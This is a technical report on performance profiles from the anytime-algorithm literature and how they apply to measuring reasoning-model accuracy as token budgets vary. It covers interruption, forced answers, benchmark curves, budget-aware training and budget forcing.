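# Performance profiles for reasoning models: measuring when extra inference compute improves accuracy

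## Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of computation used. AI researchers introduced the idea in the late 1980s for robots and medical programs that had to act before they could finish calculating. It has become useful again because of reasoning models, which are large language models that write out long reasoning before giving a final answer and are often more accurate when that reasoning is longer.

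A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. Thinking tokens are those a reasoning model generates before its final answer. Generating them takes money and time roughly in proportion to their number, so whoever pays for them usually wants a budget, meaning a limit on the compute allowed for a problem. Budgets in this report are in tokens unless money or time is specified.

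Until the early 2020s, developers improved accuracy mainly by training larger models on more text. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), and reported that accuracy rose with compute used in answering as well as in training. Developers then had a practical reason to ask how much the next thousand tokens would improve accuracy and whether the gain was worth the price, questions that the older literature on anytime algorithms had already formulated mathematically.

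### Computing against a deadline

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy of Brown University introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). They imagined a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone hidden behind a partition places objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object between the moment it comes into view and the moment it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes the image, the more likely it is to label the object correctly. A conventional algorithm suits this job badly because it gives no answer until it finishes and doesn't improve that answer afterwards. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that a scheduler could suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that would return some answer whenever they stopped, and whose answers would improve with time in a well-behaved way. The last two properties distinguish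 anytime algorithms from ordinary ones.

The same paper sorted procedures by the shape of their curves. A conventional algorithm shows "one-shot improvement", with zero value up to some moment and a constant value from then on. Other curves rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling. Most later work studied the class with diminishing returns, defined in the paper as curves that rise continuously with a slope that never increases.

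A year earlier, Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, had developed a similar idea using a medical example. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) criticized complexity theorists for studying almost nothing but the resources needed to run an algorithm to completion, as if an unfinished calculation were worthless. He proposed separating the value of a result from the loss caused by waiting for it. In his example, a program in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient with changing respiratory symptoms has a certain condition, because the treatment is costly. The program uses a simulation that makes the estimate more precise the longer it runs. But the patient is struggling to breathe, so an expert physician has supplied a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product of the precision and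 the discount factor rises, peaks and then declines, although the precision is still improving.

Horvitz then considered a sicker patient, for whom the value of a result is discounted more steeply with delay. A cruder method whose precision rises faster at the start now beats the simulation that was previously the better choice. A performance profile alone therefore never determines the right budget. Two people with the same profile can rationally stop at different points because delay harms one more than the other.

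Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalized this idea in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treat a computation as an action that is worth taking only if the expected improvement in the eventual decision exceeds the loss from the delay. The expected improvement minus that loss is the marginal value of computation, and the theory of when to stop a run developed from this concept.

Shlomo Zilberstein, Russell's former doctoral student, developed this into something closer to an engineering method. It involves measuring the performance profile of each component of a system, using the profiles to divide the time among the components, then monitoring the run and adjusting. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, also distinguished three meanings of "quality": the degree of certainty that a result is correct, its closeness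 to the exact answer, and its level of detail.

### From a cloud of runs to a curve

Engineers can rarely derive a profile mathematically, so they have to run the algorithm many times and collect statistics. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) illustrates this with the travelling-salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Exact solutions become impractical as the number of cities grows, but a simple algorithm can improve a random tour by repeatedly removing a few links, reconnecting the pieces differently, and keeping the new tour if it is shorter. Zilberstein ran an algorithm of this type on many randomly generated maps and recorded each run's duration and the quality of its tour, defined as the proportion by which the tour had shrunk from its starting length.

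Each run supplies one point (t, q), a time and a quality. Plotted together, the points form a cloud with some thickness, because the same number of seconds takes one map further than another. The average of q at each t, joined up across all values of t, is the performance profile:

Q(t) = E[q | t]

The expectation runs over problem instances and over the algorithm's own random choices.

With a reasoning model, quality usually has two values, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The cloud becomes two horizontal rows of points, and the height of the curve at any budget is the share of points in the upper row. For one problem, that height is the probability of a correct answer, and the curve is a single-problem profile. The average of the single-problem profiles over a set of problems is a benchmark profile, which published plots normally show.

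The shape of a performance profile can differ considerably between components of one system. In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) drew profiles for a simulated robot courier that delivers parcels on a grid where obstacles occupy a fifth of the locations. A courier without a planned path has to work its way around obstacles and takes about three times as long as the distance alone would suggest, compared with 1.07 times for a courier with a complete plan. For path planning, the expected time saved grows linearly with planning time until the path is complete. For improving the order of deliveries, the curve rises steeply and then flattens as the tour approaches its optimum. Boddy and Dean also note that one algorithm can have several profiles, one for each attribute of interest in the result.

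For curves of the bending kind, Zilberstein's 1996 survey reports a formula from Boddy and Dean's work:

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is a rate that depends on the algorithm and the type of problem. If λ is 0.1 per second, the expected quality is 0.63 after ten seconds, 0.86 after twenty, and 0.95 after thirty. The gains shrink because each ten-second interval closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to perfect quality. The formula is convenient because a single number describes the whole curve, but it relies on the strong assumptions that quality never falls and that enough time always brings it arbitrarily close to perfect.

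An expected value discards information. An algorithm that always reaches quality 0.6 and one that reaches 1 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the rest have the same Q(t), and a user might feel very differently about them. The conditional performance profile

Pr(q_out | q_in, t)

restores the spread, because it gives a whole probability distribution over output quality. It also adds a dependence on the quality of the input. Zilberstein had in mind systems such as a speech recogniser that first classifies the speaker's accent, then proposes matching utterances, then checks which of them make linguistic sense. A second spent on the middle stage buys less if the first stage got the accent wrong, and nobody can divide the time sensibly without knowing how much less. The 1994 paper simplifies the distribution to its mean and draws one curve for each level of input quality.

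Both of these profiles describe a run from its start. The dynamic performance profile, which Eric Hansen and Zilberstein used in later work on monitoring, describes a run from wherever it has got to:

Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt)

This is the probability that a run whose current result has quality q_i will have a result of quality q_j after a further Δt of computation. On the exponential curve above, average quality after twenty seconds is 0.86. If a run has reached only 0.5 by then, deciding whether to continue it requires a forecast that starts from 0.5. This more precise forecast is possible only if q_i can be observed while the algorithm is running, and the formula assumes that future quality depends only on current quality and the additional computation time.

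Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré used the name "performance profile" in 2002 for a different plot, which compares optimisation software by the share of test problems that each solver finishes within a given multiple of the fastest solver's time. Reinforcement learning researchers use the name for a plot of the share of runs that score above each threshold. Neither plot shows how answer quality changes with compute, which is the sense used here.

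### Interruptible and contract algorithms

The tour-improving algorithm is interruptible, which means a user can stop it at any moment and get its current tour. A contract algorithm needs to know its compute allowance before it starts, because it sets its internal parameters to fit. If the user stops it early, it may have nothing useful to return. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, while interruptible ones are more convenient to use.

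One long run of an interruptible algorithm passes through every point on its performance profile. For a contract algorithm, Q(t) is the quality after time t when the algorithm was allotted t from the start, so each point needs a separate run. A four-minute contract run halted after two minutes does not reach Q(2) and may produce no result.

Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 that any contract algorithm can be made interruptible with a bounded increase in running time. The method is to run it repeatedly with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to return the result of the last run that finished. Runs of length 1, 2, 4, …, 2^k together take 2^(k+1) − 1 units of time. Suppose the interruption comes at time T ≥ 1, when the longest finished run has length 2^k. The next run, of length 2^(k+1), has not finished, so T < 2^(k+2) − 1 < 4 · 2^k. The longest finished run is therefore longer than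 T/4.

For example, if the user interrupts after 1,000 seconds, the 256-second contract has already ended, at 511 seconds, and the 512-second contract would not have ended until 1,023. The user gets the 256-second result, just above the 250 seconds that the theorem guarantees. The worst moment to interrupt is immediately before a contract ends, because its time has been used but its result is not yet available. If the user had interrupted at 511 seconds, just as the 256-second contract finished, the loss would have been a factor of about two.

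Researchers call the worst-case factor the acceleration ratio because the machine would have to run faster by that factor to make up for the loss. If each contract is *a* times as long as the one before, the ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1) (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020, *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*). Doubling the length each time gives the minimum ratio of 4, while *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3 both give 4.5.

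No cleverer sequence does better on one processor. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved this, and Bernstein and colleagues gave an argument that covers any number of processors. In the case of one processor it goes as follows. Let H_k be the total length of the first k contracts, and suppose a schedule has ratio r. An interruption just before contract k + 1 ends finds only contract k, whose length is H_k − H_(k−1), so H_(k+1) ≤ r(H_k − H_(k−1)). Dividing by H_k and writing P_k for H_(k+1)/H_k turns this into

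P_k ≤ r(1 − 1/P_(k−1))

If r is below 4, then r(1 − 1/p) is smaller than p for every positive p, because the quadratic p² − rp + r has no real root. The growth factors P_k would then fall at every step. They cannot fall below 1, so they would approach some limit d with d ≤ r(1 − 1/d), which contradicts the first inequality. So r is at least 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, doubling schedules are the only ones that reach the optimum.

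A scheduler can beat the bound if it has more processors or a forecast of the interruption time. The formula in Bernstein and colleagues gives a ratio of about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and the ratio approaches 1 as processors are added. Angelopoulos and Kamali study the use of a forecast. They scale the contract lengths so that one contract ends exactly at the forecast time, which cuts the loss to a factor of two when the forecast is right and still guarantees four when it is wrong. Because an interruption just before the forecast time brings the loss back to four, they also propose aiming the contract to end somewhat earlier.

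The quality lost when a user gets a result from a quarter of the available time depends on the performance profile and on when the user interrupts. On the exponential curve with λ = 0.1, a user who interrupts at 40 seconds and gets a ten-second result has quality 0.63, where 0.98 was possible. At 200 seconds, the same factor of four lowers quality by less than 0.01. The theorem also assumes that longer contracts give results at least as good as shorter ones. Otherwise there would be no reason to return the result of the longest contract.

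### Seven desirable properties

Zilberstein's survey lists the properties that a designer would like an anytime algorithm to have:

- Measurable quality: there is a precise way to determine how good an approximate result is, for instance by comparison with the correct one.
- Recognisable quality: the program can determine that quality cheaply while it runs.
- Monotonicity: quality never falls as time or input quality increases.
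- Consistency: quality at a given time varies little between runs, so a forecast is worth making.
- Diminishing returns: the improvements are largest early and shrink later.
- Interruptibility: stopping at any moment yields some answer.
- Preemptability: a scheduler can suspend the algorithm and resume it with minimal overhead.

Measurable quality and recognisable quality are easy to confuse. If quality means closeness to the shortest possible tour, an experimenter who has computed the optimum for a set of test maps can measure it exactly, but the program cannot recognise it on a new map because it has no optimum to compare with. The program does know the length of each tour it finds, so it can ensure monotonicity with almost no extra computation by storing the shortest tour so far and returning that one. An algorithm with no quick check on its answers lacks this safeguard, so an evaluator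 has to measure whether its curve keeps rising.

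## Which anytime assumptions a reasoning model meets

Zilberstein based his seven properties on programs like the tour improver, which can always give a complete answer and tell a better answer from a worse one. A reasoning model can do neither without help. It writes one long text, and in an ordinary run the answer appears only at the end. Some of the properties still hold, and others hold only if an engineer adds something. Whether the curve can fall depends partly on how the evaluator limits the run.

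### Quality when answers are only right or wrong

Measurable quality is the easiest property to satisfy. Most evaluators use a benchmark, a set of test problems with an answer key. Many developers use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly.

An AIME answer, however, is marked either right or wrong. An answer that is off by one earns nothing, whereas a traveling salesman tour that is 5% too long is nearly as good as the shortest one. Q is therefore the probability of a correct answer, and a value of 0.6 on one problem means that about six in ten attempts are right.

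Some tasks do allow partial credit. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on trip planning, where a request specifies constraints such as the number of cities, the total length of the trip and the days in each place. A rule-based program scores each itinerary by the share of these constraints it meets. The researchers cut off each model's reasoning after 100 tokens, 200 and so on up to 800, and each time asked for an itinerary based on the reasoning so far. Grok-3, a model from xAI, met 75% of the constraints at the last cut-off and 67% on average over all eight. On AIME, with cut-offs from 200 to 1,600 tokens, it got 24% right at the last cut-off and 11% on average. So its plans were close to their final quality for most of the range, while its AIME accuracy averaged less than half its final level.

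Whether quality is graded or all-or-nothing is partly the evaluator's choice. The scoring proposed with this trip-planning benchmark counts only exact matches, which suits a traveller who has no use for an itinerary that misses one city.

### Interrupting and resuming a run

If a token limit cuts off a reasoning model while it is still thinking, there is usually no answer to mark. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, a cap of 4,000 tokens cut off 96% of its runs.

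The remedy is to force a provisional answer. The researchers kept the reasoning the model had already written, added the marker that ends the thinking phase and a cue for the final answer, and let the model write a short reply. At the 4,000-token cap, this raised accuracy by 56 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, 14.5 on a set of programming problems and 9 on AIME. Blind guessing among GPQA's four options could account for up to about 24 of the 56 points, but guessing would account for almost none of the gain on AIME. In some AIME runs, then, the model could already give the right answer thousands of tokens before it would have stopped.

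Forcing an answer makes a reasoning model interruptible, and the only overhead is the tokens of the reply. This is much less than the overhead of the doubling schedule for contract algorithms, which can waste three quarters of the available time. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) limits the reply to 128 tokens.

Preemptability requires little overhead, because a run needs only the text written so far to continue. A scheduler can store that text and resume the run later, though the model must process the text again if the hardware has discarded its intermediate results. The run can also continue after a forced answer, because the model can write the answer on a copy of the text. Qi and colleagues suggest that a busy service could cut requests short once their answers are accurate enough, and continue the same reasoning if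 capacity allows.

Pausing may reduce accuracy if the system also has to shorten the text. *InftyThink+* (2026) studies models that reason in rounds and start each new round from a summary of the last. In some runs, the model had to summarise after 5,000 tokens or at a random point between 3,000 and 6,000, instead of choosing when to do so. Without further training, accuracy fell by about one point on the 2024 AIME and by less than two on the 2025 AIME, and rose slightly on an easier contest. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of this size may be noise.

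### Keeping the best answer so far

A reasoning model usually fails to meet the assumption of recognisable quality. Suppose a run gives the provisional answers 204, 204 and 96 after 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and 204 is correct. The tour improver would have kept its better result. A program can store all three of the model's answers, but it cannot rank them without the answer key, which is not available when the model is needed.

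A checker removes the difficulty. For example, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, so the system can return the first proof that passes. The system then returns a correct answer if any candidate is correct, so the curve cannot fall as the budget grows. A test suite does the same for code, but less reliably, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. Trip planning is unusual because the quality of a plan is both graded and recognisable. The request contains the constraints, so a program could check each draft and keep the best one.

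Without a checker, monotonicity is only an assumption. Qi and colleagues argue that accuracy should rise steadily with the length of the reasoning, "assuming a perfect summary policy", meaning a model that always extracts the best answer from what it has written. A weaker version is that extra text can't make an ideal reader's answers worse on average, because an ideal reader of 8,000 tokens could ignore the second half. Real models can write a mistaken revision and then base their answer on it, and on some tasks measured accuracy does fall with longer reasoning.

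Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, state the assumption for a model with a token cap as "More room cannot hurt". They argue that a longer allowance can always reproduce a shorter chain of reasoning. This is correct if the cap only cuts the run off and the model doesn't know about it. A run that finishes with the right answer in 1,500 tokens is the same run whether the cap is 2,000 or 4,000. A run that hits the 2,000-token cap scores zero, so a higher cap can only improve its score. Accuracy therefore can't fall as the cap rises, apart from sampling noise.

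Forcing the model to answer when its budget runs out removes the guarantee that accuracy never falls as the budget grows, because a run can have the correct answer at 2,000 tokens and abandon it by 4,000. Telling the model its budget also removes the guarantee, because it changes the text from the first word. Whether accuracy can fall therefore depends on how the budget is applied, even for the same model.

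If an evaluator finds that accuracy peaks at 8,000 tokens, whoever deploys the model can stop it there even when more tokens are available. Average accuracy then no longer falls as the token budget grows, for problems similar to the ones measured, but this doesn't recover the 204 in any particular run.

### From single problems to a benchmark curve

If q_i(b) is the single-problem profile of problem i, the benchmark profile over n problems is

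Q(b) = (1/n) · Σ q_i(b)

Suppose each problem i has a fixed threshold τ_i, so that the model always solves it with at least τ_i tokens and never with fewer. Then q_i is a step from 0 to 1 at τ_i, the shape that Dean and Boddy called one-shot improvement. The benchmark profile Q(b) is the share of problems with τ_i ≤ b, which is the cumulative distribution of τ_i across the benchmark.

If a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 40 need 1,000 tokens, 30 need 4,000, 20 need 16,000, and 10 are beyond the model at any length, then its profile is zero below 1,000 tokens, 40% from 1,000 to 4,000, 70% from 4,000 to 16,000, and 90% from there on. If the problems had hundreds of different token requirements instead of three, the benchmark profile would rise smoothly, although the profile of each solvable problem would still be a single step.

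The shape of the rise depends only on how the needs are distributed. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, so that as many problems need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens as between 10,000 and 100,000. Then within that range

Q(b) = log(b/1,000) / log(1,000)

and doubling the budget always adds the same amount:

Q(2b) − Q(b) = log 2 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.10

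This is log-linear scaling, at ten percentage points per doubling of tokens. Accuracy is 33% at 10,000 tokens, 67% at 100,000 and 100% at 1,000,000. Evaluators have reported roughly this pattern on several benchmarks. The derivation does not depend on a special law of reasoning, only on problems whose token requirements are spread widely and evenly across orders of magnitude. It also implies that accuracy must stop rising once every problem in the benchmark is solved.

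Log-linear scaling is compatible with diminishing returns, although a logarithmic axis can hide them. In the example, 1,000 additional tokens raise accuracy by ten points when the starting budget is 1,000 tokens, by 1.4 points when it is 10,000 and by 0.14 points when it is 100,000. The gain per token is inversely proportional to the number of tokens already used.

The length a problem needs also varies from run to run, which bears on consistency. Let T be the length at which a run finishes with the right answer, with T infinite if the answer is wrong. Under a bare cap, q_i(b) equals the probability that T ≤ b, whether or not the problem has a fixed threshold. Each run that ends in the right answer has a step at its own T, and the problem's profile averages over all runs, including those that never succeed.

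At q = 0.5, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, so consistency is at its worst. Averages vary much less. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their measurements with three random seeds on the same questions, the fitted accuracy ceilings had an average standard deviation of only 0.16 points across seeds. The benchmark profile can therefore reliably predict overall accuracy on thousands of similar problems, but it predicts poorly whether the next answer will be correct.

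A benchmark profile also doesn't determine the single-problem profiles. A score of 50% is consistent with a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, or with one that has an even chance of solving each problem. Only repeated runs on each problem can distinguish these cases.

### Evidence for thresholds

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the threshold picture. They gave five chat models mathematics questions with 31 prompts, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations", or word limits. Answers of similar length tended to be about equally accurate, whatever their style.

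For each question, the researchers looked for a token complexity, the answer length above which a model is right and below which it is wrong. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when its answer was longer than about 53 tokens and wrong when it was shorter, for all but two of the 31 prompts. Across models and benchmarks, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong. The thresholds also predicted each prompt's overall accuracy with an average relative error of 1% to 6%.

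These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis. The researchers chose each threshold to fit the same 31 answers they then used to judge it. Questions that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, count as perfect fits although they show no step. There may be many such questions, since GPT-4o answered 42% of the questions in one of the three benchmarks correctly with no reasoning. The answers also averaged at most a few hundred tokens, far shorter than those of current reasoning models, and all the questions were mathematical.

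The hypothesis gives an upper bound on the accuracy that better token allocation could achieve. If somebody knew every problem's token complexity in advance, the best use of a limited total would be to solve the problems that need the fewest tokens first and skip those that no budget can solve. In the 100-problem example, an average of 1,600 tokens per problem is enough to solve the 70 easiest, which gives 70% accuracy. A uniform cap of 1,600 tokens gives 40%.

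Lee and colleagues found that ordinary prompts fell well short of this bound, especially on the harder benchmarks. They came close to it by first having the model answer without reasoning, then asking for a longer attempt only if that answer was wrong. This procedure requires a perfect verifier, which a deployed model doesn't have. They used the answer key as the verifier, so the result shows how much is lost without recognisability.

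The work of Nguyen and colleagues describes the aggregate curve. They capped the output of five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens, on four benchmarks, and fitted the accuracy at cap g with

A(g) = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

p_max is the model's accuracy with no cap, and the fraction after it is the thinking gain, the share of p_max that the model reaches at cap g. The model reaches half of p_max at g₀, and κ sets how steeply the S-shaped curve rises. When the researchers left out one cap and predicted the accuracy there from the other caps, this curve's typical error was 3.6 points, compared with 11.7 for a curve with diminishing returns throughout.

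If the threshold picture is right, the fitted midpoint g₀ should be close to the length of a typical solution, and it was in the four cases the researchers checked. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had a g₀ of 256 tokens and a median answer length of 264 tokens. In the worst match, g₀ was 414 tokens and the median answer length was 484.

The parameter κ connects this formula with log-linear scaling because it measures how widely the needs are spread, with a lower κ meaning a wider spread. Qwen2.5-7B has κ = 6.9 on grade-school mathematics, and the formula places 73 of its 87 points of accuracy between 181 and 362 tokens, a single doubling. Gemma-3-12B has κ = 2.4 on competition problems, and the steepest doubling adds 30 of its 75 points. An even wider spread would give a long, nearly straight middle section on a logarithmic axis.

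Zavidnyi and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B on AIME show a similar S-shape at much greater lengths:

| Cap (tokens) | Runs that finish | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 9% |
| 16,000 | 33% | 34% |
| 32,000 | 67% | 65% |
| 64,000 | 93% | 79% |

Accuracy roughly follows the share of runs that finish. Each extra thousand tokens adds 2.2 points between 4,000 and 8,000, then 3.1, then 2.0, and 0.4 after 32,000. The assumption of diminishing returns therefore fails at small budgets and holds once many runs have room to finish. Boddy and Dean's exponential curve, which is steepest at the start, would poorly describe this model under a bare cap.

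This evidence doesn't show whether longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. Both the thinking-gain formula and a curve measured with bare caps can only rise, so a good fit is not evidence about curves with forced answers. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that their models had short solutions, with midpoints between 137 and 478 tokens. They expect the shape to carry over to longer reasoning, but not the numbers.

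### Training a model to answer at any budget

Developers can change the profile through training. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem under a fixed cap and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. A run that hits the cap gets no reward, so training favours runs that finish in time.

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way with a 4,000-token cap. At that budget, its AIME accuracy was 35 points higher than the original model's. At 64,000 tokens it was 30 points lower, because the trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens on average while the original wrote 27,000. Removing the trained model's final answer and adding "Wait" to make it continue did not improve AIME accuracy at the largest budget. The two profiles cross, so the better model depends on the budget, and testing only at the training cap would not reveal the loss at 64,000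 tokens.

AnytimeReasoner, a method from Qi and colleagues, rewards a model at several token budgets at once. It lets the model reason for up to 8,000 tokens, forces an answer after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and scores all four. A run that first reaches the right answer between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and keeps it, scores 0, 0, 1, 1. Each stretch of reasoning gets credit for the answers that come after it. With equal weights, each stretch up to token 6,000 earns one half, and the last stretch earns one quarter because only one answer follows it. A run that is right from the first cut-off earns full credit at the start, which favours solving problems early. The method also trains the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, which ordinary training neglects.

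They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five benchmarks and 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens, their model's accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary one. At 8,000 tokens the figures were 52.5% and 50.7%, so the average gain was larger at smaller budgets.

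Rewarding early answers explains only part of this. A variant that also practised forced answers at all four budgets, but rewarded the reasoning only for the last one, reached 44.9% on average and 52.7% at the end. Better practice at answering and a less noisy training signal therefore explain about two thirds of the average gain. The main evaluation also stopped at the largest training budget, and experiments by Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that the damage appears above it. When they added forced answers to training with a single 8,000-token cap, both the loss at 64,000 tokens and the gain at 8,000 nearly vanished.

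Another approach is to train the model to follow a budget stated in its prompt, which makes it a contract algorithm. An ordinary model isn't one, since Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models without such training largely ignore the budget. *Engagement Process* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with stated budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and found that high accuracy without a limit doesn't imply that a model can adapt to one.

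Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, feed the budget into the network as a numerical signal. They also add a progress term to the reward at each cut-off. The term is positive when the answer has changed from wrong to right since the previous cut-off and negative when it has changed from right to wrong. They report up to 8.3% better accuracy than AnytimeReasoner at tight budgets, and 34% fewer tokens than reasoning without a limit.

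The progress term discourages harmful revisions less than it appears to. If r_1, …, r_M are the marks at successive cut-offs, the progress terms are r_1, r_2 − r_1, and so on up to r_M − r_(M−1), which sum to r_M. Because the training objective averages these terms over a whole run, they only give extra weight to the answer at the largest budget. A run that goes from right to wrong and back to right has the same total progress as one that was right throughout, and it loses only the ordinary marks for the cut-offs at which it was wrong.

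## Choosing how to vary the token budget

A bare token cap and a forced answer can produce differently shaped curves for the same model. An evaluator can also vary compute by asking the model to think less, making it think longer, or running a second attempt, and each method changes the run differently. A reasoning model therefore has several performance profiles, and an evaluator has to know what the curve is for before choosing how to measure it.

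### Sorting runs by length

The least demanding method is to let the model finish every problem without controlling how long it reasons. The evaluator records the length of each run and whether the answer was right, then plots accuracy against length. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) did this with two sets of graduate-level questions and found that longer reasoning generally went with lower accuracy.

When a model chooses how long to think, plotting its accuracy against length can make thinking look harmful even when it helps. Difficulty is a confounder here, because the model thinks longer about harder problems and also gets more of them wrong. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. The model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and solves 90% of them. It spends 10,000 on each hard problem and solves 30%, but would solve only 10% if it had to answer after 2,000.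 Plotted by length, accuracy falls from 90% at 2,000 tokens to 30% at 10,000. Yet over the whole benchmark, a budget of 2,000 tokens per problem gives 50% accuracy and a budget of 10,000 gives 60%. The longer budget triples accuracy on the hard problems, but the plot doesn't show this because its two ends contain different problems.

Comparing repeated runs of the same problem keeps difficulty constant. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this for AIME problems and found that accuracy on several of them rose with run length, peaked and then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each run's length with the average length of correct runs on the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions the model solved only some of the time, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average. Accuracy was high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any length.

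Even then, the comparison doesn't show what a shorter budget would do, because luck also affects length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled runs from their model until one fitted under a length limit. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Their explanation is that a run is short when the model starts on the right approach, and long when it starts on a wrong one and has to backtrack. Cutting off a run that started on a wrong approach wouldn't put it on the right one. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions needed longer thinking, but that among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were more often right.

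Recorded lengths do give a valid curve if the evaluator calculates accuracy at each budget as the share of all runs, including the longer ones, that finished within the budget with the right answer. In the example this gives 45% at 2,000 tokens and 60% at 10,000. The result is the curve for a bare cap, so one batch of uncapped runs is enough to calculate it at every budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues calculated their bare-cap accuracies this way.

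### Cutting a finished trace

A finished run can also be used to find out what the model would have answered earlier. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) take the first B tokens of the trace (the written reasoning) and force the model to give a provisional answer of at most 48 tokens. They can repeat this at as many values of B as they like.

One of their problems says that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asks for Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the researchers collected seven provisional answers:

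| Thinking tokens kept | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first two answers are Allen's present age, so the model seems to have skipped the last step. It then gave two wrong numbers before settling on 109. This run's profile is a single step from 0 to 1 between 384 and 512 tokens, and the model spent the second half of its reasoning confirming an answer it already had.

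With this method, each provisional answer took four or five tokens, so seven of them added only about 3% to the length of the run. If the intermediate results from processing the trace have been discarded, the model also has to process the trace again for each answer, which takes more compute.

The wording and length of the forced reply can distort the curve. Dong and colleagues forced a reply at the end of the complete trace, just as they did at earlier points, so that any two answers differ only in the reasoning before them. Zavidnyi and colleagues allowed 120 tokens for an AIME answer, 16 for a multiple-choice answer and 1,024 for a program. A short limit works only if the model answers when asked. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that, when asked for a final answer, sometimes kept correcting itself until it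 ran out of tokens mid-sentence.

Forcing the model to answer can matter even at very large budgets. At 64,000 tokens, 45% of Qwen3.5-4B's runs on programming problems were still unfinished, and forcing an answer raised accuracy from 44% to 54%.

The model wasn't told that these traces would be cut short, so the curve measures how early the right answer is available in its ordinary reasoning. The model might do better at a small budget if it planned for one, for example by skipping a second check of its answer, and this curve doesn't measure that.

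### Budget forcing

Cutting a trace only shows what happens up to the point where the model would have stopped. Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, can either shorten or extend a trace. If the model thinks past a chosen limit, the software ends its thinking and makes it answer. If the model tries to stop too early, the software replaces the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait", and the model continues. In their illustration, the model counts two letters r in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

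The researchers made s1-32B by further training an existing chat model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Budget forcing raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. Accuracy flattened after six extensions, and the researchers warn that preventing the model from stopping too often can send it into repetitive loops. Extending the thinking twice with "Wait" gave 16 correct answers on AIME, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word each gave 15. That one-problem difference is too small to show that the word matters.

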